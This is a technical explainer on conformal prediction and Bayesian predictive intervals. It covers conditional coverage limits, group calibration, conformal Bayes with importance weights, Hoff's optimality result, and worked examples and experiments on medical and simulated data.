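Marginal coverage averages over both the past data and the new case. Training-conditional coverage holds the past data fixed, so it is the long-run success rate for a hospital that calibrates once and then treats many patients. Group-conditional coverage counts only new cases in a group G, such as patients over 80, and input-conditional coverage counts only new cases with exactly the input x₀. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, adds coverage given the true label, such as coverage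 among patients who have a disease.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who gives every patient a 95 per cent interval for the effect of a drug on blood pressure. The intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still have 95 per cent coverage overall, if coverage for older patients is high enough.

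The size of a group limits how far its coverage can fall below the average, because at worst the group contains all of the errors. If marginal coverage is 1 − α, a group that makes up a share p of the cases has coverage of at least 1 − α/p. At the 90 per cent level, any half of the cases has at least 80 per cent coverage and any fifth has at least 50 per cent, but a tenth may have none.

### An example with two noise levels

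Suppose the laboratory uses two instruments with normal errors, one with standard deviation 0.5 and the other with standard deviation 2. Each takes half of the readings, but the records do not show which instrument took each one. The laboratory has so many past readings that it knows θ almost exactly.

A Bayesian analyst assumes normal errors with one unknown variance. The posterior concentrates on the average variance, (0.25 + 4)/2 = 2.125, which gives a standard deviation of 1.46 and a 90 per cent interval of θ ± 2.40. A conformal analyst uses absolute residuals and sets the threshold at their 90th percentile, which gives θ ± 2.56. The table also shows the results when the noisy instrument takes only a tenth of the readings.

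| Share of noisy readings | Method | Half-width | Coverage, precise readings | Coverage, noisy readings | Coverage, all readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Constant-variance Gaussian | 2.40 | 100 per cent | 77 per cent | 88 per cent |
| Half | Conformal | 2.56 | 100 per cent | 80 per cent | 90 per cent |
| A tenth | Constant-variance Gaussian | 1.30 | 99 per cent | 48 per cent | 94 per cent |
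| A tenth | Conformal | 1.01 | 96 per cent | 39 per cent | 90 per cent |

When half the readings are noisy, conformal prediction brings average coverage to 90 per cent, but it covers only 80 per cent of the noisy readings, the lowest possible for half the cases at that average. When a tenth are noisy, the Gaussian interval is too wide on average, so conformal prediction narrows it, which makes coverage worse for the noisy readings.

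A better likelihood does not solve this problem by itself. A Bayesian who correctly models the errors as an equal mixture of the two normal distributions still gets θ ± 2.56, which covers only 80 per cent of the noisy readings. If the records include the instrument used for each reading, a model with a separate variance for each instrument gives θ ± 0.82 for the precise one and θ ± 3.29 for the noisy one, with 90 per cent coverage for each. The average half-width also falls from 2.56 to 2.06.

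### Coverage from a single calibration set

In split conformal prediction, training-conditional coverage is the share of all possible new cases whose scores are at most the threshold, which is the kth smallest of the n calibration scores. If the cases are IID and the scores are continuous, the shares of new cases that would score below each calibration score are n independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The coverage is the kth smallest of these draws, so it has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

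With 100 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is 91 and coverage follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution, with mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.03. About 45 per cent of calibration sets give coverage below 90 per cent, and about one in 18 gives coverage below 85 per cent. Coverage is much less certain for the hospital that calibrated on nine patients at the 80 per cent level, which has a 7 per cent chance of coverage below 60 per cent.

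Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which typically keeps coverage between 88 and 92 per cent at the 90 per cent level. A user with fewer cases can choose a higher threshold. With 100 cases, using the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st gives coverage of at least 90 per cent for about 98 per cent of calibration sets. Vovk also gives a simpler but cruder rule, which subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from α, where δ is the acceptable probability of an unlucky calibration set. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this rule needs about 150 cases to give a usable threshold.

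The coverage of Bayesian intervals varies in the same way, even if the model is right. Suppose the laboratory's errors do have variance 1 and the analyst uses a flat prior. If the average of nine readings equals θ, the 90 per cent interval contains 92 per cent of new readings. If the average is two standard errors from θ, it contains 85 per cent. The analyst does not know how far the readings' average is from θ. The stated 90 per cent is the mean coverage over the possible values of θ, weighted by the posterior.

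### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

A larger calibration set brings coverage close to its nominal level on average over new cases, but not for each input. Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage at every input without assumptions about the distribution. Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved a closely related result in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*.

Vovk's theorem applies to any method that has coverage of at least 1 − α at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data. It concerns inputs that have zero probability of recurring exactly, such as a precise blood pressure. At almost all of these inputs, the prediction set for a numerical outcome is infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α. When the outcome is a category, the set includes each label with probability at least 1 − α, however implausible the label is. A method can meet this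 coverage requirement without looking at the data by reporting the set of all possible outcomes with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise.

The proof uses the fact that a finite sample can miss a small group entirely. Suppose a method gives a finite interval for patients with a certain blood pressure, and a narrow band around that pressure contains one patient in a million. Suppose also that a second population is identical except that outcomes in the band are spread over an enormous range. A sample of 1,000 patients has a 99.9 per cent chance of including nobody from the band, so the data, and therefore the prediction sets, are almost always the same in both populations. In the second population, the sets for patients in the band must be long enough to contain most of that range. We can make the range as large as we like, so no finite length is enough in the first population either.

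A Bayesian model avoids the theorem by ruling out populations like the second one. For example, a linear regression with normal errors of constant variance rules out a hidden band of unusual patients. If the model is right, the standard prediction interval has the correct coverage at every input, but the analyst loses this guarantee if the model is wrong. Lei and Wasserman make the weaker assumption that the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the input, and they construct conformal sets whose input-conditional coverage approaches the nominal level as the sample grows.

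Barber and colleagues studied a weaker requirement, that coverage be at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, without the groups being named in advance. An ordinary conformal method run at level 1 − αδ meets this requirement, because even if all its misses fell in one such group, that group's miss rate would be at most α. To guarantee 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, the method must run at 99.5 per cent. For normal errors with standard deviation 1, this increases the interval's half-width from 1.96 to 2.81. Barber and colleagues proved that, when the inputs are continuous, no method that meets the requirement can produce substantially shorter intervals on average.

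The proof draws a very large list of cases from the population and treats the list as a population of its own. No two cases on the list share an input, so the cases with extreme outcomes can be defined as a group by their inputs alone. The method must reach 95 per cent coverage in that group too, so its prediction sets must usually include extreme outcomes, which makes them long.

### Calibrating each group separately

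Neither theorem rules out guarantees for groups that the analyst chooses beforehand. In Mondrian conformal prediction, the analyst divides the cases into non-overlapping groups and calibrates each group separately, as Fong and Holmes did with schools. Each group then has coverage of at least 1 − α.

If the laboratory's records name the instrument, calibrating each instrument separately gives θ ± 0.82 for the precise one and θ ± 3.29 for the noisy one, the same intervals as the Bayesian model with two variances. Without the records, the laboratory can still get adequate coverage for the noisy readings by setting overall coverage to 95 per cent. This gives θ ± 3.29 for every reading, which is four times as wide as necessary for the precise instrument.

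The groups may also depend on the true label. Vovk uses this to control the error rates for spam and for legitimate email separately, because losing a legitimate message usually does more harm than letting spam through. For each candidate label, the method compares the new message only with past messages that have that label.

Each group needs its own calibration cases. If a hospital divides 100 cases equally among ten groups, the 90 per cent threshold in each group is the largest of ten scores. The marginal guarantee holds in every group, but each group's calibration set has an 11 per cent chance of giving coverage below 80 per cent. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, describe the same difficulty in aircraft design, where engineers want error intervals for each region of an aircraft but have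 few cases for some regions because data are costly. They propose a guarantee about the coverage that a single calibration set will give, and this guarantee remains informative with small samples.

### Overlapping groups and reweightings

A patient can be over 80, diabetic and female, so the groups that matter often overlap. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle overlaps by rewriting conditional coverage as a condition on weighted averages. A set has coverage of exactly 1 − α at almost every input if and only if

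E[ f(x) × (1{y ∈ C(x)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every function f

where E is the average over data sets and new cases, and 1{y ∈ C(x)} is 1 if the set contains the outcome and 0 otherwise. The function f gives some inputs more weight than others. If f is 1 everywhere, the condition is exact marginal coverage. If f is 1 for diabetics and 0 for everyone else, it is exact coverage for diabetics. No useful method can satisfy the condition for every f, so Gibbs and colleagues require it only for a family of functions that the user chooses.

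Their method replaces the single threshold q̂ with a threshold g(x) that depends on the input. They fit g by quantile regression, which at α = 0.1 penalises a threshold that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. As in full conformal prediction, they repeat the fit for each candidate outcome, with the new case and that outcome included in the data. g must come from the same family of functions as the weights f. For overlapping groups, g(x) is the sum of the adjustments for the groups that the patient belongs to.

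At the best fit, no small change to g within the family reduces the total penalty. So for any f in the family, the share of scores at or below g(x), weighted by f, is 1 − α among all n + 1 cases, apart from a few scores that may equal g(x) exactly. Because the new case is exchangeable with the others, the same weighted condition holds for it on average.

Coverage is at least 1 − α for every group in the family. If the scores are continuous, it exceeds 1 − α by at most the number of groups divided by the product of n + 1 and the group's share of the population. For example, with α = 0.1, n = 1,000 calibration cases and ten groups, a group that contains a fifth of the population has coverage between 90 and 95 per cent. A randomised version of the method gives exactly 90 per cent.

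The family cannot grow without limit, because if g has more adjustable coefficients than there are cases, it can match every score exactly, and the prediction set then contains every outcome. Gibbs and colleagues allow richer families by adding a penalty for complicated thresholds. With the penalty, the method no longer guarantees exact coverage, but it can estimate how far coverage departs from the nominal level for a given f.

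### Better scores and better models

Instead of correcting the threshold, an analyst can improve the score. Dividing each residual by an estimate σ̂(x) of its typical size would solve the two-instrument problem if the estimate were right. Suppose half of the readings come from the noisy instrument, whose errors are four times as large as the precise one's. If the model for σ̂ puts the ratio at 3, conformal prediction covers 85 per cent of the noisy readings. If it puts the ratio at 2, conformal prediction covers only 81 per cent of them, hardly more than with no scaling. Marginal coverage is 90 per cent in every case, so the analyst can't use it to tell which model of the noise is better.

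For classification, Angelopoulos and Bates report that using 1 minus the estimated probability of the true label as the score gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover too few of the hard cases. An alternative they describe, called adaptive prediction sets, uses the sum of the estimated probabilities from the most probable label down to the true one. If the estimated probabilities were perfect, these sets would have the right coverage for every input.

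A score that seems natural can still distribute the errors badly. Lei and Wasserman give an example in which x and y are independent standard normal variables. The smallest region of the plane that holds 90 per cent of the joint probability is a disc of radius 2.15, so using the joint density as the score produces that disc. The resulting interval for y has 97 per cent coverage at x = 0 and 56 per cent at x = 2. For the 3 per cent of cases with x more than 2.15 from zero, the prediction set is empty. Since x carries no information about y, the best interval is −1.645 to 1.645 at every x, and using the density of y given x as the score produces that interval.

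Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, prove that such errors can persist however much data the analyst collects. Their theorem concerns split conformal prediction with absolute residuals. The fitted predictions must settle on some function μ̃(x) as the sample grows, but μ̃ need not be the true average outcome. Under mild conditions on the errors, coverage at input x₀ then converges to

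P( |y − μ̃(x)| ≤ q | x = x₀ )

where q is the value that a share 1 − α of all absolute residuals do not exceed. This limit can differ from 1 − α if μ̃ is wrong or if the noise varies with the input.

Suppose the hospital's model is right on average for nine-tenths of patients but predicts stays three days too short for the remaining tenth, and the random errors are normal with a standard deviation of one day. With enough calibration data, the 90 per cent conformal interval approaches the prediction ± 2.24 days. That interval covers 97.5 per cent of the majority and 22 per cent of the minority, who may well be the sickest patients. Conformal calibration sets the width so that average coverage is 90 per cent, but it doesn't correct the three-day error. A model that corrected it would need only ± 1.64 days to cover 90 per cent of both groups. The limiting coverage of a misspecified Bayesian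 interval has a similar formula, except that the model determines the width.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a way to find such failures. They apply the finished conformal method to held-out cases, record whether each set contained the outcome, and train a classifier to predict this from the inputs. The average distance between the predicted probabilities and the target coverage, 1 − α, measures how uneven the coverage is. They report undercoverage and overcoverage separately. In four simulated settings with 2,000 cases each, they used this measure to rank nine interval methods. The weighted rank correlation with the true order was between 0.78 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

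Estimating coverage at every input can be as hard as learning the whole distribution of outcomes at each one. A classifier that estimates coverage from the recorded inputs can find only the failures that those inputs help to predict. For example, if a laboratory never recorded which instrument took each reading, the correct coverage estimate could be 90 per cent at every input even though a fifth of the noisy instrument's readings fall outside their intervals.

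## Conformal Bayes: posterior predictive densities as conformity scores

The conformal guarantee holds for any permitted score, but the size of the prediction sets depends on the score. A natural choice is a Bayesian model's posterior predictive density, which is higher for outcomes that the model and the past data make more probable. Conformal Bayes is full conformal prediction with this density as the conformity score. Wasserman and others proposed it for models simple enough to solve with algebra, and Fong and Holmes later made it practical for any model from which an analyst can draw posterior samples.

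### Why the density is a permitted score

Full conformal prediction allows any score that treats all n + 1 cases alike. Let D⁺ be the n past cases together with the new input x and a candidate outcome y. The posterior given D⁺ is

π(θ | D⁺) ∝ π(θ) × f(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × f(yₙ | xₙ, θ) × f(y | x, θ)

The posterior given D⁺, like the ordinary posterior, does not depend on the order of the cases. The score of case i is p(yᵢ | xᵢ, D⁺), the posterior predictive density at that case's outcome. If the cases are exchangeable and the candidate is the true outcome, the n + 1 scores are also exchangeable and the rank argument applies, even if the likelihood or prior is wrong.

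As with residuals, the fit has to include the candidate, because a model fitted only to the past cases would tend to give them higher predictive densities than the new one.

The same problem can arise with tuning constants. The lasso, for example, is a linear regression that penalises large weights, and the analyst must choose the size of the penalty. Choosing it from only the n past cases and then running full conformal prediction treats the new case differently from the others, which invalidates the guarantee. A Bayesian can instead put a prior on the penalty, so that each refit adjusts it using all n + 1 cases.

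### A worked example

Suppose the laboratory's nine readings are 0.4, 1.0, 1.3, 1.7, 2.0, 2.2, 2.6, 3.1 and 3.7, which average 2. The model is N(θ, 1) with the prior N(0, 1), as before, and α is 0.2. Once the candidate y is included, the posterior mean is (18 + y)/11. The predictive density falls with distance from this mean, so ranking by density is the same as ranking by closeness to the mean.

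For the candidate 3.6, the posterior mean is 1.96, which is 1.64 away. Only one reading, 3.7, lies at least as far from the mean, so the p-value is 2/10 and the set excludes 3.6. For the candidate 3.5, the readings 0.4 and 3.7 lie further away than the candidate, so the p-value is 3/10 and the set includes 3.5. Deliu and Liseo give a formula from earlier work that finds the exact ends of the interval for normal models without a grid of candidates. The table shows the results of applying it to these readings and to three altered versions of them.

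| Nine readings | Credible predictive interval | Conformal Bayes interval |
|---|---|---|
| As above, mean 2 | 0.46 to 3.14 | 0.21 to 3.51 |
| Mean 2, twice the spread | 0.46 to 3.14 | −1.20 to 5.40 |
| Original spread, mean 10 | 7.66 to 10.34 | 6.43 to 11.10 |
| Original spread, mean 100 | 88.66 to 91.34 | 76.43 to 101.10 |

When the spread doubles, the conformal interval doubles in length and the credible interval does not change. In the last two rows the prior is wrong. When the readings are around 100, the credible interval contains none of them. The conformal interval contains eight of the nine, but it is 25 units long because the prior pulls the posterior mean well below the readings. For example, for a candidate of 80, the posterior mean is 89.1, which is closer to 80 than to any actual reading, so 80 counts as typical.

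Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron (2026) warn in *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* that under a normal prior of this kind, the sets keep their coverage but can become arbitrarily large. More data reduce the problem; in the example, the extra length is roughly 2/n times the distance between the prior mean and the readings.

### Add-one-in weights

Most models have no such formula, and analysts sample from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that produces a long sequence of random draws and can take minutes or hours. Running it again for every candidate outcome of every new case would usually take far too long. Fong and Holmes avoid this because the posteriors with and without the candidate differ by a single factor:

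π(θ | D⁺) = π(θ | D) f(y | x, θ) / ∫ f(y | x, θ) π(θ | D) dθ

Averaging f(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) over this posterior gives the score of case i:

p(yᵢ | xᵢ, D⁺) = ∫ f(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) f(y | x, θ) π(θ | D) dθ / ∫ f(y | x, θ) π(θ | D) dθ

Both integrals are averages over π(θ | D), the posterior from the past data alone. The analyst already has draws θ₁, …, θ_T from it, so

p(yᵢ | xᵢ, D⁺) ≈ Σₜ wₜ f(yᵢ | xᵢ, θₜ), with wₜ = f(y | x, θₜ) / Σₛ f(y | x, θₛ)

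Posterior draws that make the candidate value more probable get more weight. This is a form of importance sampling, which reweights draws from one distribution to estimate averages under another.

1. Fit the model once to the n past cases and draw T values of θ from the posterior.
2. Compute the likelihood of every past case under every draw, and store the results.
3. For each candidate y on a grid, compute its likelihood under every draw and rescale these values to add up to 1. These are the weights.
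4. Use the weights to compute the scores of the n past cases and of the candidate.
5. Include y in the set if the share of the n + 1 scores that are no greater than the candidate's own exceeds α.

Each new case adds T likelihood evaluations per past case and per candidate, plus one matrix multiplication per candidate. In the diabetes experiment described below, sampling took about 22 seconds. Computing the conformal sets for a whole test set then took 0.7 seconds, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary Bayesian intervals. Refitting a cross-validated lasso for every candidate and test patient would have taken about 17 minutes.

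### When the weights become unstable

The estimate is poor if a few draws have most of the weight. The usual measure of this concentration is the effective sample size, 1/Σwₜ², which equals T if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single draw has all the weight.

In the laboratory example, the posterior from nine readings is N(1.8, 0.1). With 8,000 independent draws, the effective sample size is about 7,000 for a candidate at either end of the 80 per cent credible interval and only about 60 for one eight units from the centre. A candidate that far out is normally well outside the conformal set, so the error does no harm. But if the model greatly understates the noise, the conformal set has to extend well beyond the credible interval, where the weights are most uneven. Fong and Holmes saw the effective sample size fall faster with their bad prior for the diabetes data for this reason, although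 it remained adequate at the 80 per cent level.

The weights can also fail when the new case has high leverage, meaning that adding it would move the posterior a long way. This can happen when the new input is unlike any past input or when the model has many parameters. Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber (2026), in *Approximating full conformal prediction*, point out that the approximation has no distribution-free guarantee of its own. The past cases enter through the posterior draws and the new case enters through the weights, so with a finite number of draws the scores are not symmetric between past and new cases. In their simulated linear regression with 100 past cases and a nominal level of 90 per cent, coverage was about right with 20 inputs but fell far below 90 per cent as the number of inputs approached 100.

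Their correction compares the candidate with each past case in turn. For each past case i, the method samples from the posterior given the other n − 1 past cases, uses weights to add both case i and the candidate, and checks which of the two fits worse. The set excludes the candidate if it fits worse in at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of these n comparisons. Because each comparison treats the two cases alike, coverage is at least 1 − 2α however poor the weights are, and in the simulations it stayed close to 90 per cent. The correction generally needs n model fits, although there is a shortcut for Bayesian models. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues repeated the diabetes experiment, the uncorrected and corrected sets both had coverage of 79.86 per cent and the same average length, so the uncorrected method was good enough there.

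### Hoff's optimality theorem

Many scores give valid sets, so a Bayesian needs a reason to prefer the predictive density. Hoff (2021), in *Bayes-optimal prediction with frequentist coverage control*, supplies one. His theorem measures a prediction rule by the expected volume of its sets (their length, for a single numerical outcome), averaged over data sets and over a prior π on the possible distributions of the data. It has these conditions:

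- The outcomes are independent draws from one unknown distribution, which may be any distribution with a density. For discrete outcomes, volume means the number of values in the set, and any distribution is allowed.
- The prior gives positive probability to a set of possible data sets if and only if that set has positive volume.
- The space of outcomes meets some technical requirements, which ordinary numerical and categorical outcomes satisfy.

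Under these conditions, conformal prediction with the leave-one-out predictive density as the score produces prediction sets with the smallest average volume among all rules with the same coverage under every distribution. The leave-one-out density of case i is p(yᵢ | the other n cases), where the other cases include the candidate.

A sketch of the proof shows where this density comes from. Take n + 1 outcomes without their order, so that each is equally likely to be the new one. The class of distributions is so large that a rule with coverage of exactly 1 − α under all of them must also have exactly that coverage for almost every such collection. In effect, the rule must miss the same number of outcomes in each collection, and can choose only which ones to miss. Missing yᵢ shortens the sets for data made up of the other n outcomes. This saves most on average if the prior makes those n outcomes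 probable. But

p(yᵢ | the others) = p(all n + 1 outcomes) / p(the others)

and the numerator is the same for every i. The best outcomes to miss are therefore those with the lowest leave-one-out density.

Fong and Holmes's algorithm leaves case i in the fit when scoring it, so the theorem does not automatically cover the algorithm. For the normal model above, scoring with or without case i in the fit ranks the cases identically and gives the same set. Deliu and Liseo show that the rankings can differ for binomial counts. An analyst can compute the leave-one-out version from the same posterior draws by dividing each weight by f(yᵢ | xᵢ, θₜ), but this requires separate weights for every past case. The division also makes the weights less stable, because the likelihood of an unusual past case can be close to zero. In the appendix to their paper, Fong and Holmes report that the leave-one-out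 version took 307 milliseconds for one test patient and their own took 12. Both gave the same interval, up to the spacing of the grid.

Their method fails for a model that passes through every data point, such as a noiseless Gaussian process (a prior over curves). All n + 1 cases then fit perfectly, so every candidate ties with the past cases and the prediction set is the whole line. The leave-one-out version still works for these models.

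"Optimal" here means best on average over the prior, so the theorem guarantees little about distributions to which the prior gives little weight. Hoff gives the example of a prior that allows only normal distributions. The sets still have exact coverage for every distribution with a density, and should be small if the true distribution is normal, but may be large if it is far from normal. This also explains the 25-unit interval for readings around 100. Such readings are almost impossible under the prior N(0, 1), so long sets there add almost nothing to the average that the optimal sets minimise.

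### The cost when the Gaussian model is right

If the Bayesian model is correct, its credible interval is already valid, and conformalising it can only reduce efficiency. Burnaev and Vovk (2014), in *Efficiency of conformalized ridge regression*, calculated the loss for ridge regression. They score each case by the rank of its signed residual, counted from the nearer end of the list, so cases with the largest and smallest residuals conform least. They assume that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution with a non-singular second-moment matrix, that the true weights are independent of the inputs, and that the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus normal noise with constant variance σ².

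Under these assumptions, the gap between corresponding ends of the Bayesian and conformal intervals is approximately normal in large samples, with mean zero and a standard deviation proportional to σ/√n. The conformal interval is therefore not systematically longer at this order of approximation. Its ends are just noisier. For a regression with an intercept and σ = 1, the formula gives these standard deviations:

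| Nominal level | Bayesian half-width, large n | Typical gap at n = 100 | Typical gap at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 1.28 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 90 per cent | 1.64 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| 99 per cent | 2.58 | 0.48 | 0.048 |

The gap is larger at high nominal levels because the conformal method estimates the ends of the interval from the few residuals in the tails. The Bayesian method is given σ and the normal shape, so it can calculate the tails without observing them. The theorem holds even if the prior on the weights is wrong, and it also holds for ordinary least squares. In experiments in *Hedging predictions in machine learning*, a similar conformal version of ridge regression appeared as good as the Bayes-optimal predictor.

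Burnaev and Vovk's result also means that the conformal interval has approximately correct coverage at each input if the Gaussian model holds. When the model is wrong, only marginal coverage is guaranteed.

### Good and bad priors on the diabetes data

Fong and Holmes tested conformal Bayes at a nominal level of 80 per cent. One of their data sets records ten measurements and the progress of the disease for 442 people with diabetes. They rescaled the outcome to a standard deviation of 1, fitted a linear regression with normal errors, and held out 30 per cent of the patients in each of 50 random splits. The Bayesian intervals were good under a reasonable prior for the noise. They also tried a bad prior, which strongly favoured very small noise. In another test, they replaced the priors on the regression weights with one that pulled the weights almost to zero.

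| Prior | Bayesian coverage | Conformal Bayes coverage | Bayesian length | Conformal Bayes length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 0.806 | 0.808 | 1.84 | 1.87 |
| Noise much too small | 0.563 | 0.809 | 1.14 | 1.87 |
| Weights almost zero | 0.779 | 0.809 | 2.56 | 2.60 |

With the reasonable prior, conformalising lengthens the intervals by less than 2 per cent. The bad noise prior ruins the Bayesian intervals but has no effect on the conformal ones, probably because it hardly changes the fitted line and so leaves the ranking of the patients much the same. With the bad prior on the weights, the predictions are poor and the estimated noise rises to compensate, so Bayesian coverage falls only slightly. Both intervals become about 40 per cent longer, and conformal calibration cannot recover the information that the prior has suppressed.

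On the Boston housing data, even the reasonable prior gave Bayesian intervals with coverage of 0.860 and an average length of 1.35, compared with 0.800 and 1.12 for conformal Bayes. Fong and Holmes attribute the extra coverage and length to errors with heavier tails than the normal distribution, which inflate the estimated variance. As in the 2001 comparison on ridge regression, random splitting guaranteed exchangeability, which conformal prediction assumes.

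### Why some sets are empty

The Wisconsin breast-cancer data contain 30 measurements of cell nuclei for each of 569 tumours, labelled benign or malignant. Fong and Holmes fitted a logistic regression to estimate the probability that a tumour is malignant. The Bayesian set is the smallest set of labels that has at least 80 per cent of the predictive probability. Its coverage was 0.990, compared with 0.812 for conformal Bayes.

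This gap does not show that the Bayesian model is wrong. Even perfectly calibrated probabilities would give coverage well above 80 per cent, because each Bayesian set must contain at least one label, and the tumours are so easy to classify that this label is usually almost certain to be correct. The conformal sets had coverage of about 80 per cent because they contained no label for 18.6 per cent of the tumours.

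For example, suppose the model gives most past tumours a probability above 0.99 for their true label. A new tumour with a probability of 0.7 for benign and 0.3 for malignant conforms worse than most past cases whichever label it receives. Both p-values can then fall below 0.2, in which case the set excludes both labels.

| Outcome of the prediction | Bayesian sets | Conformal Bayes sets |
|---|---|---|
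| Both labels | 5.9 per cent | 0 |
| No label | 0 | 18.6 per cent |
| Errors among single-label sets | 1.1 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

An empty set never contains the true class, so a doctor who sees one knows it is one of the misses the guarantee permits. It is still informative, because it marks a case that is unusual or hard to classify under the model. Fong and Holmes suggest reporting the Bayesian probability when the set is empty. Another option is to lower α, since tolerating a 20 per cent miss rate makes little sense for a classifier that is wrong about 1 per cent of the time.

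The pattern depends on the data. Voice recordings from people with and without Parkinson's disease are harder to classify, and only 7 per cent of the conformal sets for 195 such recordings were empty. When a conformal set contained a single label, that label was wrong 12.4 per cent of the time, compared with 6.4 per cent for the Bayesian sets. The Bayesian sets contained both labels for 31 per cent of the recordings.

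### Conformal hierarchical models

Conformal Bayes ranks a pupil only against others from the same school, but the score can come from a hierarchical model fitted to all the schools. In the version Fong and Holmes tested, each group has its own regression coefficients θⱼ, drawn from a common normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, and all groups share one noise level τ. Reordering the cases within a group does not change the posterior, so the ranking is valid for each group separately. The importance weights have the same form as before, f(y | x, θⱼ, τ), and can be computed from the draws of θⱼ and τ alone.

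The simulation had five groups with ten past cases each. When all groups had the same noise, overall coverage was 0.798 for the Bayesian intervals and 0.808 for conformal Bayes, with average lengths of 2.77 and 3.13. In a second simulation, the noise differed between groups, so the model was wrong.

| Group | True noise (standard deviation) | Bayesian coverage | Conformal Bayes coverage | Bayesian length | Conformal Bayes length |
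|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 0.826 | 0.786 | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.522 | 0.812 | 3.61 | 7.27 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.974 | 0.824 | 3.59 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 3.57 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 3.61 | 3.47 |
| Overall | | 0.830 | 0.811 | 3.61 | 3.65 |

The Bayesian intervals have almost the same length in every group because the model has only one noise level. Their overall coverage of 0.830 looks fine, but in one group nearly half of the intervals miss the outcome. Conformal Bayes doubles the length in that group and cuts it by two-thirds in the group with the least noise. A Bayesian could make a similar correction by giving each group its own variance, but would first have to notice that the noise differs between groups.

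Sharing information between groups also shortens the conformal intervals. When Fong and Holmes ran split conformal prediction separately in each group, the average length was 3.97 in the first simulation and 4.45 in the second, compared with 3.13 and 3.65 for conformal Bayes.

The hierarchical model cannot make up for having too few cases to rank in a group. Fong and Holmes also analysed radon levels in 919 homes across 85 Minnesota counties, about half of which had four measurements or fewer. With four past homes, the highest coverage a finite interval can guarantee is 80 per cent, and with one it is 50 per cent. In one county with a single measurement, the prediction set for a first-floor reading was either empty or the whole real line, depending on α. The analyst can choose a different α for each county because each is ranked separately, but counties with few measurements still get a weaker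 guarantee.

### Disagreement as a warning

Fong and Holmes recommend computing both intervals, because a large difference between them may mean that the model is misspecified. This takes little extra computation, and with the bad noise prior the difference is obvious, with average lengths of 1.14 and 1.87. Burnaev and Vovk's theorem roughly indicates how much the intervals should differ by chance alone. With 309 training patients in each split and noise of about 0.7, the two 80 per cent intervals should typically differ by about 0.06 at each end if the model is right. The observed difference is about 0.37 at each end.

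Comparing the two kinds of set can also mislead. In the breast-cancer data they differ greatly because there are only two labels, whether or not the model is right. In small groups they differ because the conformal threshold is noisy. Agreement between the sets is even weaker evidence about the model. The prior that pulled the diabetes weights almost to zero gave intervals of nearly equal length (2.56 and 2.60), although both were much longer than necessary. In the five-group simulation the overall lengths were also close (3.61 and 3.65), and only the comparison within groups revealed the problem.

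### What the conformalised interval loses

The most important loss with conformal Bayes is that an interval's posterior predictive probability, given the observed data, need not equal the nominal level, as it always does for a credible predictive interval. The 80 per cent conformal Bayes interval from 0.21 to 3.51 holds 88 per cent of that probability. An empty set holds none of it, and an infinite one holds all of it. Fong and Holmes find the Bayesian statement more persuasive when an expert has chosen the prior carefully and the model is well specified.

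The conformal step uses the predictive density only to rank cases. A hospital cannot use the resulting prediction set to calculate the probability that a patient will stay more than ten days, the expected cost of the stay, or the chance that two patients will both need a bed on Friday. It can still calculate these from the posterior predictive distribution, but the conformal guarantee does not cover them.

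Correct knowledge can also fail to improve the interval. Suppose the manufacturer has established that the laboratory's errors have variance 1. With a flat prior, the conformal Bayes interval is the same whatever variance the analyst assumes, because the variance does not affect the ranking of the conformity scores. A Bayesian who knows the variance can give a useful 95 per cent interval after one reading, but conformal Bayes gives the whole real line until the laboratory has 19 readings, however good the prior information is.

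## Other ways of combining the two

Conformal Bayes ranks the cases by a posterior predictive density, and the ranks give marginal coverage. Other hybrids use the Bayesian part differently, for example to learn a prior from neighbouring areas, average several models or correct a biased predictor. Some also change the guarantee, so that it holds for most calibration sets instead of on average over them, or applies to the posterior instead of real outcomes. These choices determine what is lost when the prior is bad.

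### Split conformal Bayes

Conformal Bayes has to update the posterior for every candidate outcome, although importance weights make each update take little computation. Deliu and Liseo describe a split version that needs only one fit. The analyst computes the posterior from the training part of the data, scores the calibration cases with the resulting predictive distribution, and takes the usual threshold. The score is then a fixed function, so marginal coverage is at least 1 − α whatever the likelihood and prior.

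Deliu and Liseo compare four scores. The first is the outcome's distance from the posterior predictive mean. The second is a Bayesian form of conformalized quantile regression that takes its limits from the central 1 − α interval of the predictive distribution. The third uses the predictive density at the outcome directly, and the fourth subtracts that density from the density at the distribution's peak.

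They tested the methods on 1,000 data sets of 20 counts, each count being the number of successes in 20 trials with a success probability of 0.7. They used a nominal level of 90 per cent and Jeffreys' prior, a standard noninformative choice. Every conformal version reached the nominal coverage. The split versions varied more and gave slightly longer sets than the full versions, as one would expect when an equal split leaves ten counts for calibration and the threshold is the largest of their ten scores. The quantile score was somewhat conservative, and the other scores performed about equally well.

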